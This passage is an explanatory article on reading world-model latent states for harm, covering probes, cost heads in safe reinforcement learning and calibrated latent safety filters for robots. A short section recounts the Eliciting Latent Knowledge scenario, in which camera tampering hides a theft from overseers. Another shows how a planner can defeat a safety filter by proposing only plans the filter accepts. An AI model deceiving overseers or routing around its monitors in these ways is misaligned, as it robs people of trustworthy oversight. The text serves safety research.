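# Reading a World Model's Latent State for Harm and Other Specific Consequences

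## World models, latent states and two ways to read them

A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop, usually given a sequence of actions. Robots, driving systems and game-playing agents use world models to simulate a plan before acting on it. Many of these models turn what a camera records into a list of numbers, called the latent state or the latent, and predict how those numbers will change instead of predicting images. The predicted numbers may already encode a collision or a spill, but a person cannot find it by looking at them because nobody has assigned a meaning to each number. Researchers therefore add small models that take the latent as input and each answer one chosen question, such as whether an object is present, whether something will break or whether a person will be hurt.

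Suppose a robot arm is clearing dishes from a table. A vase stands near the edge, a person sits opposite with one hand on the tabletop, and a single camera films from the side. The arm is about to reach past the vase for a cup. Whoever has to approve that movement wants to know whether the vase will break and whether the arm will hit the person's hand.

### From a camera image to an imagined future

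The encoder is the part of a world model that turns an observation $o$, here a camera image, into a latent:

$$z = E(o)$$

The latent is usually much smaller than the image. *World Models*, a survey of the field by Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), puts a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels at 12,288 numbers and a typical latent at 32 to 256. One exception is V-JEPA 2, a video model from Meta that has controlled real robot arms. *V-JEPA 2*, by Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), reports that the model encodes each frame as a 16 by 16 grid with 1,408 numbers in each cell, which is 360,448 numbers for an image of 196,608.

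A single image often doesn't show the whole situation. For example, the hand may be behind the vase when the camera takes the frame. Many models therefore keep a memory of earlier observations and actions. Their latent state includes both this memory and the code for the current image.

The dynamics model predicts the next latent from the current one and an action $a$:

$$z' = f(z, a)$$

In the robot version of V-JEPA 2, an action is seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for its orientation and one for how far it opens. Some dynamics models predict a single next latent, while others predict a probability distribution and sample from it, so the same reach past the vase can make it wobble in one sample and fall in another.

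Applying $f$ repeatedly produces an imagined rollout, a sequence of future latents for a planned series of actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) uses "rollout" for what the model generates and "trajectory" for what happens in the real environment. The encoder computes $z_0 = E(o)$ from the camera image, then the dynamics model computes $z_1 = f(z_0, a_0)$, $z_2 = f(z_1, a_1)$, and so on to the end of the plan. Each latent after $z_0$ is computed from the one before it, without a new camera image, so errors in one prediction carry into the next. When Assran and colleagues compared a rollout with a real recording of the same arm movements, the model had placed a cup slightly too low by the last frame.

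A planner uses rollouts to choose between actions. In the robot experiments with V-JEPA 2, a person supplied a picture of the desired result, and the planner looked for actions whose rollout ended in a latent close to that picture's latent. For each movement, it tried 800 candidates in each of ten rounds, or 8,000 imagined futures, in about 16 seconds. The arm picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials. But the planner scores each rollout only by its final distance to the goal. A broken vase would change the final latent and so increase that distance by an amount nobody chose. A blow to the hand along the way might not increase it if the hand is back in place at the end. Anyone who cares about these outcomes has to check for them separately, and no person can watch 8,000 futures per movement.

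### Models that reconstruct images and models that do not

A latent's contents depend on what the training rewards. One family of world models learns by reconstruction. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the latent, and training penalises differences from the original. The best-known example is Dreamer, a series of systems that learn behaviour inside their own rollouts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes the third version, which learned over 150 tasks with one set of settings. Dreamer's decoder can also turn a rollout into a video. The researchers gave Dreamer five frames of a maze and a list of actions, and it produced the next 45 frames.

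Joint-embedding models have no decoder. They learn to predict only the next latent, and the loss compares the prediction with what the encoder computes once the next image arrives. For LeWorldModel, a small model that Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, trained on simulated robot tasks, the main term is

$$\lVert f(z_t, a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \rVert^2$$

With this loss alone, an encoder could give every image the same latent, which would make the next latent perfectly predictable but useless. Researchers call this failure collapse. LeWorldModel avoids it by adding a second term that pushes the latents to spread out like a round Gaussian cloud. The approach is attractive because the model need not use capacity on details like the grain of the tabletop. *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints* (2026) states the criterion that such a latent should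 represent what makes future states intelligible, whether or not the image can be regenerated from it.

The drawback is that people cannot check the prediction by eye. LeWorldModel's latent is 192 numbers, and the training does not tie any one of them to a vase. Rotating all the latents together in their 192-dimensional space and adjusting the dynamics model to match leaves both terms of the loss unchanged. If the fifth number tracked the vase before the rotation, a mixture of many numbers tracks it afterwards.

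Researchers who want pictures from a joint-embedding model fix the model's weights and then train a decoder on its latents. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (2026) does this to judge how much spatial detail several such models retain, and Assran and colleagues did it for V-JEPA 2. They ran the same arm movements through the world model twice, once with the gripper closed and once with it open. In the decoded pictures for the open gripper, the cup stayed where it was.

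Such pictures need careful interpretation, though, because the decoder is itself a fitted model with limits. Assran and colleagues attribute the blurry backgrounds in their images partly to the decoder's low capacity. LeWorldModel's decoded rollouts preserve the general layout but lose the angle of the gripper, and we can't tell from the picture alone whether the latent lacks the angle or the decoder failed to draw it. Even when a picture is sharp, someone must still judge whether the hand in it is about to get hurt.

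### Prediction heads and probes

The more direct route computes the answer from the latent without producing a picture. A small model does this, and the two ways to train it differ in when the training happens and what it is allowed to change.

A prediction head is a small network, trained with the rest of the system, that predicts one chosen quantity from the latent. Dreamer has two besides its decoder. One predicts the reward, the number that the agent is learning to collect. The other predicts whether the episode continues, which in a game often means whether the player is still alive. The errors of both heads count toward the same total loss as the image reconstruction error, so they help shape the latent. The Dreamer models studied in *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still have these two heads. Safe reinforcement learning adds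 another head to predict costs, such as collisions.

MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, has no decoder. Only its predictions of reward, the value of a position and the next move shape its latent. Zidan and colleagues cite it as evidence that a model can reach superhuman play without reconstructing observations. Nothing in this kind of training makes the latent include a vase unless the vase affects the score.

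A probe is a small model that researchers fit to the latents of a finished network without changing the network. The name comes from *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which attached linear classifiers to every layer of image-recognition networks. The paper compared probes to thermometers because they take a measurement at one place and must not influence what they measure. It used the networks' original categories as targets but noted that any other label would work. This makes probes useful for world models, because researchers can look for information that a model's builders never considered. *H-JEPA* (2026), for instance, fits a separate two-layer probe for each of several quantities in a simulated robot task, including the position of a cube and the speeds of the arm's joints.

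A head or a probe becomes a reporter when someone takes its output as an answer to a question about the world. The term depends on how the network is used, not how it is built, so the same network can be a debugging tool in the laboratory and a reporter when a person relies on it to decide whether the arm may move.

### How a reporter computes its answer

The simplest reporter multiplies each number in the latent by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and so gets a score:

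$$s = w \cdot z + b$$

Suppose, unrealistically, that the latent has two numbers, and that a rollout gives $z = (1.5, 0.5)$ for the moment at which the arm passes the vase. The reporter has weights $w = (2, -1)$ and bias $b = -1$, and a high score stands for "the vase breaks". Then

$$s = 2 \times 1.5 + (-1) \times 0.5 - 1 = 1.5$$

The sigmoid function turns any score into a probability between 0 and 1:

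$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-s}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.5}} \approx 0.82$$

A score of zero gives a probability of one half, and each additional point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The weights define a direction in the space of latents, and the score measures how far the latent lies along it. The rotation described above therefore leaves a reporter's scores unchanged, provided the weights are rotated with the latents.

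The same calculation works at each step of a rollout. If the two previous latents were $(0.2, 0.6)$ and $(0.9, 0.6)$, the probabilities are 0.23, 0.55 and 0.82 as the arm approaches. A planner could reject the movement at the third step without generating an image. This assumes that predicted latents resemble the encoder's latents closely enough for weights learned on one to work on the other.

The weights come from examples. Each example pairs a latent with a consequence label $y$, the recorded answer: 1 if the vase broke, 0 if it did not. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all the examples:

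$$L = -\,[\,y \ln p + (1 - y)\ln(1 - p)\,]$$

With $p = 0.82$, the loss is about 0.20 if the vase did break and about 1.70 if it did not, so a confident wrong answer raises the loss far more than a confident right one lowers it. Dreamer trains its continuation head by the same logistic regression, but with a small multi-layer network in place of the single weighted sum. For a question with several possible answers, softmax replaces the sigmoid. For a quantity such as the distance from the gripper to the hand, the usual loss is the squared error.

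The formula also shows how training differs between heads and probes. Both use the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, $(p - y)\,z$. If the vase broke, one training step of size 1 moves the weights to about $(2.27, -0.91)$ and the bias to $-0.82$, which raises the probability for this latent to 0.89. The loss also has a slope with respect to the latent, $(p - y)\,w$. When a head is trained jointly with the encoder, this second slope passes back into the encoder and shifts the latent for similar images in the direction that signals a broken vase. Researchers block the second slope from reaching the encoder when they train a probe.

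If the vase was labelled broken in seven out of ten recorded cases with the same latent, a reporter minimises its average cross-entropy loss on those cases by answering 0.7. With enough data and capacity, the reporter therefore learns how often a label occurs given the latent. Whether that matches how often vases break depends on who or what supplied the labels.

### Three questions about a reading

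**Does the latent hold the information?** If the encoder discards information about a crack in the vase, no reporter can recover it from the latent. Assran and colleagues note that their own system's abilities are likewise limited by what its representation encodes. A poor reading could therefore mean that the latent lacks the fact or that the reporter is too simple to extract it.

A reporter may do well on its training examples but badly on a new table, on the late steps of a long rollout, or on injuries so rare that the data contain only a few. Comparing its probabilities with recorded outcomes it has not seen tests whether its readings match what happens.

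**Does the reading show what the model believes?** Here, what a model "believes" means the picture of the situation that its predictions rest on. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a plan that tampers with the cameras so that the footage looks fine whatever is really happening. A model that predicts the footage correctly may have to represent the tampering, and in that sense it "knows" something its overseers do not. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives an example in which the camera will show a diamond on its pedestal although the diamond is gone. A reporter that translates the model's own picture will say the diamond is gone, while one that predicts what a human viewer would conclude will say it is there. The same problem arises on the table if the arm blocks the camera's view of the hand just as the arm strikes it. If people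 label the outcome from the footage, they will record "unhurt", and a reporter that repeats their mistake will score perfectly against those labels.

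## Cost heads in safe reinforcement learning

Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect reward while keeping a second quantity, the cost, low. In most experiments, a simulator records a cost of 1 for every step with a violation, such as a collision, and 0 for every other step. A cost head learns to predict that number from the latent state. Before the agent acts, a planner can use the cost head to estimate how much harm a plan will do.

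### Reward under a budget

The simplest way to discourage harm is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward. For the arm at the table, somebody would then have to decide in advance how many delivered cups make up for one broken vase. If they set the penalty slightly too low, the risky reach remains the best choice. A constrained decision problem sets a limit instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big] \le d$$

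Here $\pi$ is the policy, the rule the agent uses to pick its actions, and $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and cost at step $t$. The discount $\gamma$, usually just below 1, makes later steps count less. The budget $d$ is the total cost the designer accepts in an average episode.

The limit applies only to the average across movements. With $d = 0.5$ and ignoring the discount, an arm that makes nineteen clean movements and then presses on the hand for ten steps in the twentieth exactly meets the limit. Latent safety filters are stricter because they treat any single violation as a failure.

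### One training cycle

The agent first acts, in a simulator or on real hardware, and stores the observation, action, reward and cost of every step. Training then fits the world model to the stored sequences, with the cost head's error as one more term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{dynamics}} + L_{\text{image}} + L_{\text{reward}} - \beta_c \ln p(c_t \mid z_t)$$

The weight $\beta_c$ sets how much the cost term contributes to the training loss. If the head outputs the probability of a violation, this term is the cross-entropy loss. The cost term also helps shape the latent. In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, Shmueli and Shperberg (2026) built a world model for teams of agents and added a cost head because nothing else in the training made the latent encode information about cost.

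Next, the world model imagines $H$ steps of a plan. The head predicts a cost $\hat c_t$ at each step, and the planner adds them up:

$$\hat J_C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \hat c_t + \gamma^H V_C(z_H)$$

The last term comes from a cost critic, a second network that estimates the cost incurred after the rollout ends. Without it, a plan would look harmless if its rollout ended while the arm was still swinging toward the hand.

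Suppose a five-step reach past the vase has predicted violation probabilities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30. Ignoring the discount and the critic, these sum to 0.57, so a planner with a budget of 0.5 rejects the plan. If the head instead predicted 0.15 for the last step, the sum would be 0.42 and the planner would accept the plan, even though the physical situation was the same. The sum is the expected number of steps with a violation, not the chance of at least one violation. If the steps were independent, that chance would be 48% under the original predictions, so a planner that capped it at 50% would accept the plan.

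The Lagrangian method puts a price on cost instead of rejecting plans outright. It ranks them by

$$\hat J_R - \lambda \hat J_C$$

and adjusts the price $\lambda$, called the Lagrange multiplier, after each round:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

The step size $\alpha$ sets how fast the multiplier $\lambda$ changes. The multiplier rises while the agent is over its cost budget and falls while it is under. Suppose the reach earns 10 points with an expected cost of 0.57, and a detour around the vase earns 9 with an expected cost of 0.05. Each plan's score is its points minus $\lambda$ times its expected cost. At $\lambda = 1$ the reach scores higher, 9.43 to 8.95. At $\lambda = 2$ the detour scores higher, 8.90 to 8.86. But if the cost head halves the last probability in the reach's expected cost, that cost drops to 0.42, and the reach scores 9.16 and is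 chosen again. Many systems use the same score to train a policy on imagined rollouts, and the policy then acts without planning.

### SafeDreamer

The reference design is *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023), which adds a cost head and a cost critic to the third version of Dreamer. One variant plans at every step. It samples 500 plans of 15 steps and checks each one's predicted cost against the budget. If enough plans pass, it ranks those by predicted reward; otherwise, it ranks all of them by predicted cost, lowest first. It then samples new plans around the best ones, repeats this for six rounds and carries out the first action.

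The planner multiplies a plan's average predicted cost per step by the episode's length so that it can compare a short plan with a budget for the whole episode. In an episode of 1,000 steps with a budget of 2, a 15-step plan passes only if its predicted costs sum to less than 0.03. Huang and colleagues set the budget above zero because the head predicts small positive costs even when the agent is completely safe, so a budget of zero might rule out every plan.

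The main tests used Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks in which small robots reach goals, press buttons or push boxes among obstacles. Some of the obstacles are vases, and touching or moving one counts as a cost. With camera images as input, the variant that trains a policy on imagined rollouts earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent based on Dreamer, and incurred 94.3% less cost.

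This caution reduced reward by different amounts in two racing games. In one, each step with a skidding wheel incurs a cost of 1. SafeDreamer's average cost was 0.04, against 580.1 for ordinary Dreamer, and its reward was only slightly lower (763.1 against 775.1). In the other, where the car must avoid barriers and fences, cost fell from 56.4 to 0.43, but reward also fell, from 32.2 to 25.3. In a driving simulator, the system reached its destination in all ten tests with an average cost of 2.2, while an agent trained with a fixed penalty arrived 72% of the time with a cost of 14.1. Training and testing used the same road, so the result is little evidence of performance on new ones.

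The latent also mattered, since the agent failed to reduce its cost on one navigation task when Huang and colleagues removed the image reconstruction loss. A low cost can be misleading, however, because the robots in Safety-Gymnasium start in a safe spot, so an agent that never moves incurs no cost.

### Later designs

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025) found in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* that a fixed budget causes problems early in training. While the policy is still unsafe, the cost critic predicts high costs for nearly everything, so a tight budget blocks exploration, while a loose one allows violations. Their system, SPOWL, sets a new limit at every decision. It imagines rollouts under its current safe policy, averages their predicted rewards and costs, and searches for plans with at least as much reward and no more cost. It then compares the plan's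 first action with the policy's own choice and uses the plan only if the critics rate that action no worse on either reward or cost.

The table gives average reward and cost per episode after five million steps. SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2, which ignores cost.

| Task | SPOWL: reward / cost | SafeDreamer: reward / cost | TD-MPC2: reward / cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple robot, reach goals | 26.9 / 1.5 | 12.0 / 10.3 | 27.5 / 52.3 |
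| Same robot, more obstacles | 13.7 / 4.8 | 5.2 / 0 | 27.4 / 179.0 |
| Car, reach goals | 31.3 / 1.0 | 6.6 / 0 | 34.8 / 51.2 |
| Four-legged robot, reach goals | 19.0 / 0.3 | 1.1 / 0 | 27.9 / 72.6 |

SafeDreamer's zeros come with low rewards, and Latyshev and colleagues report that it did not learn the four-legged task at all. All the systems in this comparison receive distances and joint positions as input, so it doesn't cover SafeDreamer's main results, which use camera images. This difference in input may also explain why the two papers' results conflict on reconstruction. SafeDreamer needed its reconstruction loss, but adding a decoder to SPOWL lowered its reward without improving safety. An agent that receives obstacle distances directly probably has less need for a decoder to keep obstacles in its latent state.

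SPOWL falls back on its policy partly because plans made with an inaccurate world model can be unsafe. To guard against the same kind of error, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, add a charge for uncertainty to every predicted cost:

$$\hat c_t + \kappa\,\sigma_t$$

Here $\sigma_t$ measures how much several separately trained dynamics models disagree about the next state, and $\kappa$ weights that disagreement. A penalty of 0.02 per step would raise the predicted cost of the reach with the halved probability from 0.42 to 0.52, which exceeds the budget. The method also needs a cautious policy already known to be safe. At each step, the system adds the cost incurred so far to the predicted cost of taking the proposed action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches $d$, the cautious policy takes over.

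Wendl and colleagues prove that this method keeps every training episode's expected cost within budget with high probability. The proof assumes well-calibrated uncertainty estimates, known limits on how abruptly the dynamics and costs can change, and a cautious policy that is in fact safe. It also assumes the cost function is known, but their practical version has to learn it. On a real remote-controlled race car driving around three tyres, the system stayed within budget throughout training and ended with about twice the cautious policy's reward.

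*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents ITES, which splits a long task into nearby subgoals and uses a cost model to evaluate both the subgoals and the imagined steps toward them. The cost model takes the agent's coordinates and other state variables as input, rather than the latent of a camera image, but it serves the same purpose as a cost head. ITES checks one randomly chosen imagined step instead of adding up costs over a rollout, because summing over 10 to 20 steps made training unstable and included the least reliable predictions.

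The paper also shows that a new cost model may be inaccurate early in training. Before the main training, the agent took 30,000 random steps in a maze where being close to a wall counts as a cost. After this warm start, the model identified only 20–30% of the hazardous states. It took about 500,000 steps to become competent. Even that assessment of competence used data from random movement, which may not resemble the places a trained agent visits.

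In the maze, ITES reached the goal in 88% of tests at an average cost of 15.2, under a budget of 25. SafeDreamer had a cost of 13 and never reached the goal, because it mostly stood still. On the simple goal task, ITES earned 19.6 at a cost of 32.8, while SafeDreamer earned 12 at a cost of 10.3. But the budget there was 40, so ITES was allowed far more violations than SafeDreamer is designed to permit. SafeDreamer's figures are identical to those in the SPOWL paper, which has the same three authors as the ITES paper, so the two comparisons should not count as independent evidence.

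*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a cost head with a robot arm that follows instructions in everyday language, such as putting a named object in a given place. The head takes the current latent and the next eight proposed movements and predicts the probability that each movement will make the arm touch an obstacle. The system averages the probabilities for the 16 riskiest steps of the rollout and compares the result with a budget of 0.2. This keeps many small false alarms from adding up over a long plan, but it does not protect against a large error at the worst moment. In the five-step reach, the two riskiest steps average 0.25, which is over budget, but if the head mistakenly halved the last value, the average would fall to 0.175 and the plan would pass.

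In simulation, the arm completed 53% of its tasks without a collision, against 45% for the best competing method. With obstacles in new positions, the lead shrank to about a tenth of a percentage point. On one task, removing the cost head lowered collision-free success from 48% to 38%. A head that read only the predicted future latents did slightly worse than no head, at 36%, which suggests that rollout errors had degraded its input.

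### When imagined cost is too low

Shmueli and Shperberg worked out how far imagined cost can differ from real cost. Over the $H$ imagined steps, leaving out the critic, the difference is exactly

$$J_C - \hat J_C = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \big(B_c(t) + \gamma B_V(t)\big)$$

The first term, $B_c$, is the average amount by which the head underestimates the cost in the states the real system visits. The second, $B_V$, is the amount by which errors in predicting the next latent lower the forecast of the remaining cost.

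Imagined cost was below real cost in 17 of 18 training runs. It was 33% too low in a battle from the video game StarCraft, where losing units counts as a cost, and 35% too low for a simulated running robot with a speed limit. In the battle, the head's own bias on recorded data was less than 1% of the real cost. A head can therefore be accurate on recorded latents while the planner still receives costs that are a third too low, because the imagined latents describe a future that won't happen.

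This also affects the multiplier, $\lambda$. SafeDreamer's policy-training variant updates $\lambda$ from imagined cost. If the imagined cost of the reach is 0.42 and the budget is 0.5, $\lambda$ falls, even if the real average is 0.57. Shmueli and Shperberg update it from the cost of the latest real episode, so repeated violations raise $\lambda$ whatever the head predicts. In the StarCraft battle, this change lowered the average cost from 2.49 to 2.05 at the same win rate of 95%. The improvement could be chance, because each version had only three runs and a spread of about 0.4. Setting $\lambda$ to zero raised the cost to 5.28, and fixing it at 5 made the agents avoid combat and never win.

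*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) continues these updates after training. The network's weights stay fixed during deployment, while the multiplier keeps changing in response to actual costs.

### When violations are rare

A cost head can learn from real costs only if the agent encounters enough of them. Suppose one step in 1,000 is a violation. A head that ignores the latent and always predicts a violation probability of 0.001 has a very low average cross-entropy loss, about 0.008, even though it cannot distinguish a dangerous reach from a safe one. Latyshev and colleagues found that scarce and unbalanced cost data made short-range predictions too optimistic early in training. A planner makes the problem worse because it tends to select plans whose cost the head underestimates. As the agent becomes safer, it also records fewer new violations for the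 head to learn from.

Researchers usually respond by giving violations more weight in training. Huang and colleagues found that larger weights on unsafe steps can help reduce cost. Gorbov and colleagues train their cost model on a balanced mix of safe and unsafe states, and *SafeDojo* uses 750 recordings with collisions and 750 without.

However, balancing inflates the head's predictions. If violations make up one step in 1,000 but half of the training examples, a latent that leads to a violation 1% of the time will get a prediction of about 91%. The head can still rank plans by danger, but its outputs no longer add up to an expected cost. ITES partly avoids the problem by applying its budget to a separate critic, which learns from the costs the agent incurred. *SafeDojo* calls its average a surrogate and says that staying below 0.2 does not show that the original constraint holds in deployment.

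### When one number stands for every harm

The constrained problem allows several costs, each with its own budget, but Huang and colleagues merged all safety requirements into a single cost. In their driving test, hitting another vehicle and leaving the road each had a cost of 1. In the table example, a plan with a predicted cost of 0.30 could have a 25% chance of breaking the vase and a 5% chance of hitting the hand, or the reverse. A planner given only the total treats the two plans as equal. Distinguishing them requires a separate cost head for each harm, and a separate multiplier for each harm that has its own budget.

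Earlier systems predicted named events separately. In *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future* (2017), Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained a network to predict how a player's health, ammunition and number of kills in the shooting game Doom would change after each possible action. The agent chose the action with the highest weighted sum of these predictions, and a person could change the weights after training. Kahn and colleagues applied the idea to self-driving robots, predicting collisions in 2018 and both collisions and bumpy ground in *BADGR* (2020). The labels came from the robot's own sensors. A planner could use the same predictions either to avoid bumps strictly or to accept them for a shorter route.

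*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) points out that, in earlier methods, a network that predicts the total of one fixed cost has to be retrained completely when the definition of cost changes, even if the environment works exactly as before.

Even separate heads cover only the harms that somebody chose to record. *SafeDojo*'s labels record whether the arm touched an obstacle but not how hard, so a light brush and a crushing blow get the same label. If the arm's designer records contact with the vase but forgets the hand, a plan that strikes the hand has a recorded cost of zero, and an accurate head will predict zero. Getting usable labels outside a simulator is a separate problem.

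A head can also miss a harm that the designer did record. Shmueli and Shperberg give a one-step example in which the head does not register the unsafe action. The real cost raises the multiplier without limit, but the policy stays unsafe because the predicted costs do not favor any other action.

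## Failure classifiers that check a robot's planned actions

A cost budget limits average harm, and it works only if the agent's planner stays within it. A latent safety filter separately checks every action, whether a planner, a trained policy or a human operator proposed it. The filter reads the latent that the world model predicts for the action and substitutes another action if failure would become hard to avoid. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) introduced this design for failures such as spills, which are easy to recognise in an image but hard to define by positions and speeds.

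### From a failure classifier to a safety value

The failure classifier $\ell(z)$ gives each latent a score, positive for safe and negative for failure. It learns from recorded images that a person or a simulator has labelled, by minimising a hinge loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{N_{\text{safe}}}\sum_{\text{safe}} \max\big(0,\, m - \ell(z)\big) + \frac{1}{N_{\text{fail}}}\sum_{\text{fail}} \max\big(0,\, m + \ell(z)\big)$$

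The margin $m$ is a small positive number. With $m = 0.5$, a safe latent with a score of 0.2 adds 0.3 to its class's sum, and one with a score of 0.5 or higher adds nothing. A spill with a score of 0.2 adds 0.7, and it adds nothing only if its score is $-0.5$ or lower. Without the margin, a classifier that gave every latent a score of zero would have no loss. The loss is averaged separately for each class, so a few hundred images of spills carry as much total weight as many thousands of safe ones.

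The classifier recognises only failures that have already happened. Suppose the arm has knocked the vase so hard that it will fall whatever the arm does next. While the vase is still tilting, nothing has broken, and a good classifier gives a positive score. The safety value looks further ahead:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(z, a)\big)\Big\}$$

The maximum corresponds to the robot taking the safest action available at each step, and the minimum is the worst score along the way. A negative value means that, according to the world model, no sequence of actions avoids failure. Control engineers call this kind of analysis Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. It traditionally required the robot's physical state and equations of motion, but Nakamura and colleagues used the latent and the learned dynamics model instead.

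Let the score be 1.0 when the vase is upright, 0.6 when it is tilting and $-1.0$ when it is on its side. If the vase has tilted past its balance point, every action leads to the fallen vase, so $V = \min\{0.6, -1.0\} = -1.0$. One step earlier, the vase is upright, and the arm can either keep pushing, which leads to that tilting state, or pull back to a state with a value of 0.8. The earlier state therefore has $V = \min\{1.0, \max(-1.0, 0.8)\} = 0.8$, which means the arm can still keep the vase from falling, but only by pulling back.

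The filter applies this test to the next predicted latent:

$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{proposed}} & \text{if } V\big(f(z, a_{\text{proposed}})\big) > \varepsilon \\ a_{\text{safest}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In theory $\varepsilon$ can be zero, but practitioners usually set it higher to leave room for numerical errors and delays. Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in simulation and 0.3 on a real robot. They could not solve the value equation exactly for latents with hundreds or thousands of numbers, so they approximated $V$ by reinforcement learning inside imagined rollouts. The real robot didn't have to spill anything during this stage, although the world model had already learned from recorded spills.

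Model-predictive shielding is a simpler alternative that needs no safety value. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes both methods. Shielding rolls out the proposed plan for a fixed number of steps and switches to a prepared fallback if the highest failure probability crosses a threshold. The five-step reach from the previous section peaks at 0.30, so a threshold of 0.25 would trigger the fallback. A five-step check would miss a collision at the sixth step, and somebody has to design a fallback that works.

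### What the filter prevented

The first test was a simulated car that had to steer around an obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly. The filter worked from camera images and the car's heading. It wrongly classed 0.3% of all the states compared as safe and 2.1% as unsafe. The filter was also tested from 250 starting states in which a collision was avoidable. Its safest actions avoided a collision in 240 of them, compared with 246 for a version that knew the car's true position.

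In the second test, a simulated arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not knock them over. In one recording, the safety value was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, but the classifier did not mark a failure until step 28, when they had fallen. Across 50 trials, the unfiltered policy knocked over a block in 36%, despite having been penalised for it in training. With the filter, it knocked over a block in 20% and completed the task in the other 80%.

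A competing filter estimated the risk of a future violation instead of the worst score. With a risk limit of 0.1, it reduced failures to 28%. A limit of 0.05 reduced them to 22%, but the arm then left 70% of its tasks unfinished.

Nakamura and colleagues then had a real robot arm pick up an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,000 recordings of random movements, 150 of successful lifts and 150 of spills, with failures labelled by hand. They also trained a deliberately poor policy on demonstrations in which the bag was secretly sealed, so it learned to lift from the wrong end. On its own, this policy spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 trials, often most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled them in 4 of 15, and three of those spills were a single Skittle. A good policy spilled one Skittle in 15 trials both with and without the filter, so the filter did not improve safety by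 blocking everything.

The same filter worked with bags of other colours and on a black tablecloth. It failed to prevent spills from bags of Classic and Peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognised the bags as similar but the dynamics model predicted they would move like Skittles bags.

*Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the approach to walking robots, with actions chosen to do best under the worst outside disturbance.

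### How conformal calibration sets the threshold

A threshold chosen by hand gives no indication of how many failures will get past it. Conformal calibration sets it from failures that the classifier did not see in training. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, give the rule for a score that rises with danger, such as the negative of the safety value. The filter refuses an action if its score is at least $\tau$. For $n$ held-out failures and a permitted miss rate $\delta$, compute

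$$k = \lfloor \delta\,(n + 1) \rfloor$$

and set $\tau$ to the $k$-th smallest failure score.

With 99 held-out failures and a permitted miss rate of 5%, $k = 0.05 \times 100 = 5$, so the threshold is the fifth-lowest failure score. If the five lowest scores are 0.12, 0.19, 0.27, 0.31 and 0.38, the threshold is 0.38. The score of a new failure from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The filter misses the failure only if its score is among the lowest five, which has a probability of at most 5%.

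This works for any classifier, but a bad one gives some failures very low scores, which lowers the threshold and makes the filter refuse many safe actions. The rule also needs at least 19 examples of failure for a miss rate of 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%, so a 0.1% miss rate is impractical for failures such as injuries to people's hands.

The 5% is an average over calibration sets and over every kind of failure in them. If 95 of the 99 failures are broken vases and four are blows to the hand, the four scores below the threshold could all come from the blows, so the filter could miss every blow and still meet its target. Similarly, in a simulated maze, a filter that Mootz and colleagues calibrated to miss 2% of collisions missed 15% of those caused by a movable block. The bound alone also doesn't determine how often an accepted action will cause harm, since that depends on how often dangerous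 actions are proposed.

### Why a planner can break the guarantee

The argument about the 100 places assumes that the new failure and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them wouldn't change the probabilities. This holds if they are all independent draws from the same distribution and the classifier was fixed beforehand. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left the extension to a planner's actions for future work.

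A planner's choice of actions can depend on the filter's score. Suppose the planner tries 8,000 futures and proposes only those that the filter would accept. The filter then misses every failure the planner proposes, so the miss rate among those failures is 100%, however carefully the threshold was calibrated. Even a planner that never uses the filter can cause problems if both use the same world model, because, as with cost heads, it tends to select plans whose harm the model underestimates.

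A new policy can also change how people behave. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a pedestrian crossing in front of a slow car. Recordings of such crossings stop being representative once the car speeds up, because the pedestrian reacts to it. New recordings would lead to a new safety distance and so to a new driving policy, which would change the pedestrian's behaviour again.

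Their solution is to change the policy in small steps. The car begins with a safety distance known to be large enough, records how pedestrians respond and recalibrates. Before each change of policy, it adds a margin for the most that the change could alter a pedestrian's path:

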